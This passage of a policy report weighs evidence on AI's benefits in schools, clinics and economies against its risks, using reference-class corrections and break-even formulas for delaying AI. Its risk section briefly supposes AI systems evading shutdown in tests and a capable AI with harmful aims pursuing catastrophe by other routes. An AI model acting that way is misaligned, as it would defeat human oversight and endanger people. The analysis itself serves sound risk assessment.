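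Economists who compare AI with electricity expect small gains at first and very large ones later. Like electricity, AI has many uses, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. However, economists usually call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread through the economy, so lists of general-purpose technologies leave out those that looked promising and then faded. The listed technologies can show how a successful technology spreads, but not how likely AI is to become one. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, also worried that these lists were growing too long to be credible.

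The right past cases to compare with AI depend on the claim. Trials of school programmes and adaptive software are the best guide to test scores over the next few years. Earlier phone services, including the ones that failed, are the best guide for a phone service that advises farmers. Electricity is relevant to national income over several decades, but almost useless for predicting next year's mathematics results.

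### Adjusting the Sierra Leone result

Google's trial in Sierra Leone shows how much the choice of class can change an estimate. The trial found a gain of 0.258 SD with a standard error of about 0.12 (0.115 before rounding), according to *Teaching with Gemini*. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true effect that results from chance. A forecaster can combine the trial with the record of similar programmes like this:

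combined estimate = class average + *w* × (trial result − class average)

*w* = spread² ÷ (spread² + standard error²)

This is Kahneman and Tversky's correction with a calculated weight, *w*, in place of their *r*. The spread is the standard deviation of the true effects within the class. If the effects of past programmes varied a lot, or the trial was very precise, *w* is close to 1 and the corrected estimate is close to the trial's result.

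Suppose, for illustration, that similar programmes have an average effect of 0.10 SD and a spread of 0.10. The weight on the 0.258 SD estimate is then 0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.115²), or 0.43. The combined estimate is 0.10 + 0.43 × (0.258 − 0.10), or about 0.17 SD, with a 95% range of about 0.02 to 0.32.

| Reference class | Average | Spread | Weight on the trial | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
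| Illustrative | 0.10 SD | 0.10 | 43% | 0.17 SD |
| Large trials in poorer countries (Evans and Yuan) | 0.06 SD | 0.10 | 43% | 0.15 SD |
| All trials in poorer countries (Evans and Yuan) | 0.10 SD | 0.19 | 73% | 0.22 SD |
| Practice software in poorer countries (seven results) | 0.14 SD | 0.35 | 90% | 0.25 SD |
| AI experiments (Contractor and Reyes) | 0.19 SD | 0.20 (assumed) | 75% | 0.24 SD |
| Very wide class | 0.10 SD | 0.50 | 95% | 0.25 SD |

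(For the Evans and Yuan rows, the average is the median, and the spread is the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles divided by 2.56, as for a bell curve.)

The very wide class barely changes the trial's result. Its spread of 0.50 implies that a gain of 1 SD is fairly ordinary, but no large school programme has come close to that. The estimates in the third, fourth and fifth rows are probably too high, because the results of small trials vary partly by chance. This makes the true effects look more varied than they are and puts too much weight on the new result. The estimates of 0.15 and 0.17 SD are therefore the most reasonable in the table.

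Very large successes are more common among real programmes than a bell curve allows, so the formula slightly underestimates the effect of a programme that really is exceptional. It also corrects only for chance, so the combined estimate would still be too high if the test in Sierra Leone favoured the topics that pupils had covered with Gemini.

### From twelve schools to a whole country

The estimate of 0.17 SD applies to the 12 schools in the trial. A government needs to allow for the effect shrinking when the programme expands. Mindspark's effect on mathematics in state schools was about 60% of its effect in after-school centres, and pupils took four times as long to achieve that gain. Large American tutoring programmes had effects 35 to 50% as large as the average across all tutoring trials. If Gemini lessons kept between 35 and 60% of their effect, a national programme would raise scores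 by about 0.06 to 0.10 SD.

A gain of 0.08 SD, the middle of that range, would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. That is close to the yearly gain from Khanmigo and Khan Academy in Tennessee, but less than a third of the gain Google reported. It could still be well worth having if the lessons were cheap.

This allowance may be too large. Some of the fall in the tutoring results came from luck and easier tests in the small trials, and shrinking the estimate already corrects for the luck. The large-trial estimate of 0.15 SD needs a smaller deduction because its class average comes from programmes that had already grown. The Sierra Leone programme may also be easier to copy than most because its teachers had only one day of training and no coaching afterwards, although a monitor at each school looked after the tablets.

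*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* recommends lowering a forecast and widening the range around it. The middle 80% of large trials in poorer countries had effects between −0.01 and 0.24 SD, so a ministry should plan for a range about that wide.

### The delay between electricity and higher productivity

Modest early results do not rule out large gains later. Electric motors first drove factory machinery in the 1880s, but by 1900 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories (BBC, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*). Steam engines still supplied about 80% (Devine, 1983). Electricity's share passed half by 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929.

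The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright connect this change to a surge in productivity. For about three decades, output in American manufacturing had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which points to a common cause.

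Factory owners were slow to switch to electricity because their old buildings and machines still worked. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first many owners used electric motors to turn sections of the shaft. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one department without shutting down the rest.

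The gains from electricity also depended on changes outside the factory. Power became much cheaper after about 1914 as large regional companies replaced small generators. Mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time, and industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% relative to prices, which encouraged firms to keep workers longer and use them better. David and Wright attribute the surge to these changes together with electricity, rather than to electricity alone.

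A firm that adopts a new technology first spends money and working hours on reorganising, and the benefits come later. Economists call the resulting fall and later rise in productivity a productivity J-curve. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in tens of thousands of American manufacturing businesses, using surveys covering 2017 and 2021. It found that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity at first. A different method put the loss at about 44%, but only for businesses on the edge of adopting AI, so this figure should not be taken as typical.

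Businesses that survived the early losses later grew faster. Among younger plants, the same increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was linked to abandoning management practices that had worked. The study cannot show when the gains outweighed the losses, and most of its data come from before ChatGPT. It is still useful evidence that adopting AI can hurt firms at first, even those that eventually benefit.

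Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has so far had only a small effect on US productivity growth, and that the recent improvement probably has older causes. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. According to Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, expects labour productivity to grow by about 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%, and rejects forecasts of 10%. One extra percentage point a year would still make output per hour about 22% higher after 20 years than it would otherwise be.

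Other forecasts differ widely. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at about 0.7 percentage points every year. Both forecasts multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each task. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces the difference to the numbers the economists put into this formula. There is little evidence to settle which numbers are right until firms have used AI for longer.

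A comparison with electricity is not enough on its own to excuse disappointing results, though it is often used that way. Classroom film started slowly, as electricity did, but never replaced textbooks. A better sign of large future gains would be schools and firms reorganising their work around AI and getting better results with experience. In Peru's schools, results did not improve over ten years of using laptops.

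### Is AI an exception?

People who expect AI to do better than earlier technologies can point to real differences, most obviously that AI can hold a conversation. It can explain a point again in simpler words, which no film could do, and respond to questions that the maker of a lesson never expected. This removes much of the problem of lessons pitched at the wrong level. But it does not make pupils want to learn, and most pupils in Tennessee seldom asked Khanmigo anything. Pupils can also ask AI to do their work for them, a danger that film did not pose.

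AI also keeps improving after a school has adopted it. Peru's laptops grew old and broke, but Google moved the pupils in Sierra Leone to a newer version of Gemini during the trial without replacing their tablets. This is a stronger argument than the one about conversation. Many older technologies failed because teachers had to find time to fit them into lessons, and a better AI could take over some of that work, though it could not supply a school with electricity or a clinic with medicine.

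Some AI services need no new equipment where people already have phones. The World Bank describes Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones and costs about $5 per pupil. The Bank reports that pupils gained almost a full year of learning from two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, though this figure has the usual problems of converting test scores into years of learning. Using existing phones removes the cost of buying and delivering devices, a large part of the cost of giving every child a laptop, but pupils still need supervision.

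Software that runs on local phones may still work badly in local conditions. One AI tool for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes rejected more than 20% of the images that nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. Adapting AI to such conditions takes local data and skilled people, which poor countries often lack.

AI's rapid spread is another argument for treating it differently from past technologies. In the World Bank's press release, Gill urges developing countries to hurry because AI is spreading faster than electricity and the internet did. In its main messages, the World Bank says steam took 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. It compares these figures with middle-income countries' share of ChatGPT's traffic after six months.

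These figures measure different things. The older ones measure widespread adoption, while the newer ones measure web traffic, and a country can supply a lot of traffic even when only a small share of its people use a service. By April 2025, ChatGPT had reached 5.8% of internet users in upper-middle-income countries and 4.7% in lower-middle-income ones. The older figures also cover lower-income countries, while the newer ones cover middle-income countries and leave out the poorest, where adoption was far lower. ChatGPT could spread quickly partly because the internet was already in place, after taking 20 years to get there.

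Fast spread removes one cause of disappointment, the long wait for access. But people can get access long before they get much benefit, as online courses showed. *Engines of Power* (2021) argues that general-purpose technologies take especially long to have their full effect because they require further inventions, new skills and changes in how organisations work. The time varies by industry. Hearing aid makers adopted the transistor within a decade of its invention, while telephone companies took much longer.

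The best argument that AI is an exception is that it can speed up research. If AI helps scientists develop a better vaccine or crop, people can benefit without using AI, owning a phone or learning to read, much as farmers benefited from high-yield seeds. McElheran and colleagues note that researchers have already measured gains from AI in some kinds of drug and materials discovery.

Even if AI speeds up discovery, new drugs will still need trials in people, and new seeds will still need time to multiply and farmers who can afford fertiliser. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) also cites an estimate that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, so each new advance takes more effort than the last. At that rate, an AI that doubled research productivity would make up for only about 13 years of decline. But the estimate describes research before modern AI, so it doesn't show how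 much faster research could become if AI did most of the research. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* acknowledges that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond anything in the past record, and AI is most likely to produce such an outcome by speeding up research.

### How well the evidence supports current claims

The table sorts current claims by how well the trials and the record of similar technologies support them.

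| Claim | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI can help find and treat tuberculosis where radiologists are scarce | Good | Computer-aided screening helped get patients onto treatment in a trial in Malawi |
| AI can save teachers preparation time | Good, but from one main trial | Science teachers in England saved 31%, with no detected fall in quality |
| Monsoon forecasts help farmers plan | Fairly good | Farmers in Telangana changed what they planted, and food consumption rose |
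| Supervised practice with AI raises test scores a little | Fairly good | Gains in Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Tennessee, though AI's own share is unclear |
| AI advice for clinicians makes patients healthier | Unproven | Penda's records improved, but the trial was too small to show a modest health benefit |
| AI advice makes small businesses more profitable | Weak | No average gain in Kenya, and weaker businesses did worse |
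| AI will significantly speed up growth in developing economies before 2030 | Weak | Little effect so far even in the United States, where adoption is higher |
| AI farm advice multiplies profits | Very weak | No trial has compared similar farmers |
| AI tutoring produces two years of learning in six weeks | Very weak | The figure depends on how little pupils normally learn in a year |
| AI tutors will soon transform schools | Very weak | Six earlier technologies did not, and typical gains in large trials are small |
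| AI can do in a decade what might take a century | Almost none from past cases | No earlier technology did this, and the claim has no measure |

The World Bank's overview credits an AI system with the results of the forecast trial in Telangana, but that forecast did not use AI. AI forecasts should be able to provide the same benefit wherever they are at least as accurate and arrive early enough.

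The growth claim is weak more because of its timing than its size. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises the potential growth of developing economies from 4.1% to 4.9% a year during the 2020s, and that of advanced economies from 1.2% to 3.6%. An extra 0.8 percentage points is not an absurd long-run hope. But for it to arrive before 2030, firms in developing countries would have to get through the costly early stage of adopting AI much faster than American factories did with electricity.

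The promise of a century's progress in a decade depends mostly on faster research, so trials of chatbots in schools and clinics are weak evidence against it. The best evidence for it would be new treatments and crops that reach people much sooner than earlier ones did. Until such evidence appears, governments should treat this progress as possible but not base their budgets on it.

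## Weighing uncertain benefits against risks in AI governance

A government that delays or restricts an AI system gives up any benefits the system would have brought in the meantime. Forecasts of such benefits have usually been too high, so the government should lower them before weighing them against the possible harm. How much this changes the decision depends on how large the harm could be.

### When a delay is worth its cost

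A delay is worth its cost if

reduction in risk × loss > forecast benefit given up × share likely to arrive

The reduction in risk is how much the delay lowers the probability of the harm. If a system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a year of safety work would cut that to 4%, the reduction is one percentage point, not the full 5%. The share of the predicted benefits likely to arrive adjusts for over-optimistic forecasts.

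Suppose a delay gives up a benefit forecast at 1% of one year's world consumption, but might prevent a disaster that would cost 50 years of it. The delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of disaster by 0.01 ÷ 50, which is 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000. If only 30% of the forecast benefit would have arrived, the delay breaks even at 0.006 percentage points, or about one chance in 17,000.

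| Benefit given up | Loss in a disaster | Break-even if all the benefit arrives | Break-even if 30% arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of a year's consumption | 50 years' consumption | 0.02 points | 0.006 points |
| 20% of a year's consumption | 50 years' consumption | 0.4 points | 0.12 points |
| 1% of a year's consumption | 180 years' consumption | 0.006 points | 0.002 points |
| 20% of a year's consumption | 180 years' consumption | 0.11 points | 0.03 points |

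The 20% figure allows for the lasting loss from a short delay. If AI would add one percentage point to growth every year for 20 years, starting a year late leaves consumption about 1% lower in each of those years. The 180-year figure comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. The 180-year figure includes only the loss to people already alive.

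Discounting the benefit by 70% cuts the break-even point to about a third. Estimates of the risk vary by much more. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical superforecaster gave AI about a 0.4% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the typical AI expert gave it 3%. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. When the possible loss is this large, the argument is mostly about the risk and how much a delay would reduce it.

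A government can also pay to reduce the risk without delaying anything. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even when he gives no weight to future generations. The exceptions are scenarios where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Nobody knows how effective such spending would be. In his main example, Jones assumes that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the avoidable risk.

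### A decision about a classroom chatbot

In schools, the likely harms and benefits are closer in size, so the discount can determine the decision. Suppose a ministry can give every pupil a chatbot now, or spend a year testing different versions first. The supplier forecasts a gain of 0.10 SD a year. The ministry worries that pupils will let the chatbot do their work, as they did with the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial. It puts the chance of this at 25% without testing and 5% with testing, and expects a loss of 0.20 SD in the first year of use if it happens.

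Testing prevents an expected loss of 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.04 SD. If all of the forecast gain would occur, waiting loses 0.10 SD, so the ministry should start now. If only 30% would occur, waiting loses 0.03 SD, so it should test first. Testing first is better whenever the share is below 40%.

These numbers are invented, but the size of the forecast is realistic. Large education trials typically find gains of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, or 30 to 60% of what this supplier promises, so the ministry's decision would be close and better evidence about the gain would be worth seeking. In the extinction example, similar evidence would rarely change the answer.

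### The human cost of waiting

Some people who want AI to advance quickly argue that the greatest harm from delay is the deaths that better medicine would have prevented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most careful version of this argument. It considers only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. It compares creating superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

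In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

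The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. In a second model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about three years, by which time the risk is about 10%.

Both models assume that a safe superintelligence would certainly bring the very long lives. The table instead shows the results of Bostrom's formulas with only a 10% or 1% chance of those lives, assuming that life expectancy would stay the same without them.

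| Chance that a safe launch brings 1,400-year lives | Average years left after a safe launch | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best delay | Risk at launch after that delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 | 97% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 10% | 176 | 77% | 4.2 years | 8% |
| 1% | 54 | 25% | 9.2 years | 3% |

Discounting the benefit heavily roughly triples the best delay. Yet under the now-or-never model, a one-in-four risk of killing everyone is acceptable even with a 1% chance of success, because the model counts 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Few people would take that gamble. Bostrom recognises this, and the recommended delays grow longer when he values extra years somewhat less.

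Bostrom's fuller models also distinguish between building a very capable system and releasing it. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the real system, so a pause then would reduce risk more than an equally long one earlier. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and the pause he recommends is often a few months or years. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That description fits "swift to harbor" better than "slow to berth". Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

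The models' results depend heavily on whether people would die of old age without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if other research were about to slow ageing, the best wait could be much longer, perhaps 50 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a slowdown is, although it could change his conclusion.

A simpler count of lives shows when the discount matters. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. If the delay lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 82 million of today's 8.2 billion people on average. The delay therefore costs more lives than it saves if AI would have prevented more than 13% of the deaths in that decade. That is a demanding condition, since new drugs take years to test and distribute, but it is not an impossible one. A one-year delay that cut the risk by ten points would be worth it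 even if AI could have prevented every death that year. (This count treats all deaths alike, though extinction would cost the young many more years than disease costs the old.)

### Faster growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept if AI would raise growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In the model, the highest acceptable risk is 35% if the value falls slowly, and 4.9% or 1.9% under two assumptions in which it falls faster. Under the assumption that gives 4.9%, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much better off wealth can make anyone.

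Longer lives justify much more risk than higher consumption does. If AI also halved the yearly death rate, the 4.9% limit on acceptable risk would rise to 29%. Avoiding death from cancer is worth as much to a person as avoiding death from AI, so the benefit doesn't shrink as people get richer.

Jones's formula also applies when only part of the benefit arrives. In the table, 30% of the benefit means growth of 4.4% instead of 10%, and a death rate that falls from 1% a year to 0.85% instead of 0.5%.

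| What AI is forecast to bring | Highest acceptable risk if all of it arrives | If 30% arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| Faster growth and half the death rate | 29% | 10% |

Under these assumptions, a government should care most about whether AI will reduce deaths. There is little evidence on this. The trial in Nairobi's clinics was too small to detect a modest benefit to patients, and the larger hopes depend on research that AI has not yet done.

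Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the limit. In Jones's case of infinite consumption, it lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not affect death rates, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because all those future people would live longer too. This second result depends on AI being the only way to lengthen lives. If other research could do the same a few decades later, most of those future people would live longer anyway.

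Other models give different limits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should develop transformative AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%, even if the AI would raise growth to 30% a year. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* added the option of pausing to Jones's model, and a later correction to its code showed that pausing was best in some cases the original had missed. Jones calls the yearly risk figures in one of his examples "completely made up" and says his paper cannot settle whether to stop AI. The models are useful for finding which assumptions matter, but no government should adopt one of these percentages as a safety standard.

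Harms short of extinction can also justify going slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study a technology whose dangers become clearer over time. They find that society should adopt it gradually at first and then faster. If the damage it could do grows in proportion to its productivity, society should adopt a more productive technology more slowly. Unregulated firms adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. These findings imply that a government should ask whether the possible damage is also larger before it treats a large forecast benefit as a reason to hurry.

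Joshua Gans (2024) also asks how fast to adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. According to a summary in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026), he finds that faster adoption is generally favoured if people learn about the harms by using the technology. Cars and aircraft, for example, became safer partly because engineers studied accidents. His argument suits harms that people can detect and reverse. A school that uses a chatbot can discover that it gives wrong answers and switch it off. But learning from experience works poorly for a disaster that nobody can reverse, and not at all for one that nobody survives.

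### Do forecasts of risk deserve the same discount?

If people exaggerate the benefits of new technologies, they may exaggerate the dangers as well. The psychologist Amy Orben described a repeating pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). Adults worry about what a new medium is doing to children, and politicians ask researchers for answers. The researchers start almost from scratch, and before they reach firm conclusions, adults are worrying about a newer technology. A 1941 study reported that more than half of the children it examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Similar fears followed about comics, television, video games and social media.

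Orben's cycle closely resembles the one Cuban found in promises about classroom technology. It gives a government good reason to ask for evidence when someone says that chatbots are ruining a generation. But repeated worry doesn't prove that each worry was false, and people were right to fear asbestos and leaded petrol.

Under the break-even formula, discounting the forecast benefit and the forecast reduction in risk by the same proportion does not change the decision. If only 30% of each is real, for example, the two discounts cancel out. Anyone who wants to discount one more heavily therefore needs a reason.

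One common reply is that a catastrophe without precedent has no useful base rate, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose ten earlier technologies were as powerful for their time as AI is now, and none caused human extinction. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record rules out only an average risk above about 26% per technology (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Ruling out a risk above 0.02%, the break-even point in the first example, would take about 15,000 such technologies without an extinction. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low enough to ignore.

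High estimates of catastrophic risk still need support when there is no base rate. Policymakers can ask forecasters what earlier events to expect if they are right, such as AI systems evading shutdown in tests or causing serious accidents. Forecasters should also explain each step that leads to catastrophe, just as promoters of medical AI should explain how a correct diagnosis leads to a healthier patient. If a disaster requires five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3% (0.5^5). The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a missing medicine stops the treatment, while a capable AI with harmful aims might find another route if one step failed.

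Ordinary harms from AI are already documented. The World Bank argues that harm can spread faster than benefit, because benefits need skills, infrastructure and good institutions, while a faulty system can hurt people as soon as an agency switches it on. In the Netherlands, AI-driven false accusations of child-benefit fraud affected 26,000 parents and led the government to resign. Another government's system denied a 67-year-old widow subsidised grain because it had misidentified her late husband, a street vendor, as a restaurant owner. These cases justify discounting such harms less than promised benefits, although they provide little evidence about the risk of extinction.

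The safety gain expected from a pause in AI development is also an uncertain benefit, so it should be discounted too. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail to deliver it. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, or military projects might continue in secret while civilian ones stop. Computing power and better algorithms might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. If a pause came too early and achieved nothing, people might refuse a later one that would have helped. Each of these would make a pause less effective at reducing risk, and some could make it increase risk instead.

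### Restricting new models without withdrawing old ones

The formula includes only the benefits that a restriction would take away. If a government stops a company from training a more powerful model next year, pupils can keep using the tutor they have today. The pupils in Nigeria used GPT-4 and the clinicians in Nairobi used a tool built on GPT-4o, so a pause in developing more advanced models would not have changed either trial.

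The World Bank's summary of its report supports this separation, though it does not discuss a pause. It says countries can benefit without building trillion-dollar, all-purpose models, and it recommends "small AI", low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones.

Suppose AI is forecast to bring benefits worth 1% of a year's consumption, but existing models could deliver three-quarters of that. A pause on new models would then give up only the remaining 0.25%. If 30% of that is likely to arrive, the expected loss from pausing is 0.075% of a year's consumption. If the risk is a loss of 50 years' consumption, the pause would break even by reducing the probability of that loss by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 67,000.

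The separation is weaker for the largest promises. Achieving a century's medical progress in a decade would probably require much more capable AI, and some of the abilities that would make such a system useful for research could also make it dangerous. A pause would therefore give up the faster progress people hope for. Better models might also make tutoring work for pupils who never ask for help. Some restrictions affect existing models as well as new ones. For example, a limit on data centres could raise the price of an AI tutor that already exists.

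Gan examines where a company could find computing power for extra safety research. In his example, a company developing advanced AI uses 50% of its computing power to research more capable models, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. Taking computing power from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from research on more capable models delays those models. Reducing customer service is the smaller sacrifice if customers could quickly use the computing power that the research will free up once it is finished. Otherwise, slowing the research is the smaller sacrifice.

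In one version of the model, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%. By the break-even formula, this is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be worse for customers than losing about 19 months of service (2.1 ÷ 0.11), and losing control of AI would presumably be far worse than that. Gan's probabilities are judgments rather than estimates from data, so the example doesn't show that such a trade is available.

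### Official corrections for optimism

The British Treasury's Green Book, a manual for judging public spending, tells officials to adjust their forecasts for optimism bias. The best-known adjustments come from a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald of 50 large projects. Officials start by adding up to 24% to the capital cost of an ordinary building, and up to 200% for projects that develop equipment or software. They can reduce the addition as they deal with the usual causes of overruns, such as a vague contract or an untested design.

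Those percentages cover costs, and a matching set covers delays. Benefit forecasts are harder to correct because the size of the benefits depends heavily on the type of project, as Flyvbjerg's comparison of railways and roads showed. An education ministry could build its own correction from the results of large trials. It could then require any supplier that forecasts an effect above 0.06 SD to explain what sets its product apart from the typical programme, for example by citing results from its earlier projects.

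The Green Book also asks officials to work out *switching values*, the values at which an assumption would change the recommended choice. In the classroom example, the switching value for the share of benefit likely to arrive is 40%. Publishing this figure lets critics argue about the assumption that matters most, without requiring the ministry to pretend it knows the exact share.

Staged funding lets funders use evidence to correct a forecast before they commit much money. Development Innovation Ventures, the USAID fund that earned most of its return from a few successes, offered up to $200,000 to test an idea, up to $1.5 million for one with early evidence and up to $15 million to expand one that had been shown to work. The Education Endowment Foundation in England likewise moves programmes from small pilots to trials under favourable conditions, and then to larger trials in ordinary schools.

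The World Bank recommends checking an AI tool at three levels. Officials should first test whether the model works on local data, and they need to repeat this test because the model's accuracy can change as conditions do. Next they should find out whether people use the tool as intended. Measuring whether the tool improves lives, compared with what would have happened without it, makes sense only after both checks.

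AI changes so quickly that by the time a careful trial is published, the product it tested may no longer be sold. Researchers can keep the same version throughout and get a clear result about an old model, or let the version change and record which one each person used. But some findings should outlast a particular model. For example, the finding that most pupils in Tennessee seldom asked for help is useful to anyone designing a newer tutor.

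### Voluntary standards and binding rules

In its main messages, the World Bank advises governments to begin with voluntary industry standards and to use existing laws where markets fail to protect people. The full report is more cautious. It calls for safeguards before harm spreads and warns that voluntary standards are not enough, because profit-seeking companies don't always have a reason to build safeguards in. Organisations have published or begun work on more than 800 AI standards, which explain, for example, how to test a system or assess its effects. A government can make a useful standard mandatory when people's safety or rights are at stake.

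Existing laws can do a lot to limit the risks of AI. Senegal's data protection authority refused to let a company monitor its staff with facial recognition, and a Chilean court made Google reconsider the water-intensive cooling system of a planned data centre. But laws do little if nobody can enforce them. In the World Bank's survey, 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budget was adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries. A poor country that copies a complicated foreign law may take on the burden of regulation and get little protection from it.

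Rules can also increase how much of AI's potential benefit people receive. The Bank argues that people will resist AI if they don't trust it, and cites a survey in 47 countries in which only 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems. A well-enforced rule could plausibly lead more patients or parents to accept a useful tool. But a survey of attitudes can't show how many more would accept it, so governments should not count on this effect without measuring it.

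The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI in education by risk. It bans systems that infer pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It treats systems as high-risk if they decide admissions, assess pupils' learning, choose the level of education a pupil should get, or watch for cheating in exams. A chatbot that marks pupils' answers and uses the marks to steer their learning would probably be high-risk, while one that only explains fractions probably would not.

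Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to meet requirements on data, accuracy, security and human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into other products, partly because of pressure from industry and late technical standards. The Act will not require suppliers to show that their products help pupils learn more. A school could buy a compliant product and gain nothing from it, so education ministries still need trials.

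### National school programmes

Estonia began a national programme called AI Leap in September 2025. It planned to give about 20,000 upper-secondary students access to AI tools in the first year, train about 3,000 teachers and then extend the programme to more students. The name recalls Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the 1990s. Estonia has good schools, reliable internet and few students to reach, so it has many of the supporting conditions that earlier programmes lacked. Success there would therefore not show that the programme would work in a poorer country.

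In December 2025, El Salvador's government and the AI company xAI announced a much larger programme, which would bring xAI's chatbot, Grok, to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years. The following month, the Philippines blocked Grok for five days because people had used it to create sexual images of others without their consent, and restored access after xAI added safeguards. In the earlier trial in El Salvador, Khan Academy raised mathematics scores when pupils had extra lessons and an adult in the room, so a chatbot without either could easily do less.

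A country that needs two years to bring a tool to every school can test it by choosing at random which schools get it first, as Peru did with its laptops. Suppose half of the schools start a year early and the tool raises scores by 0.05 SD. Making the other half wait means a one-time loss averaging 0.025 SD per pupil across the country. But the ministry finds out whether the tool works before paying for the second half, and can change or cancel the programme if it doesn't.
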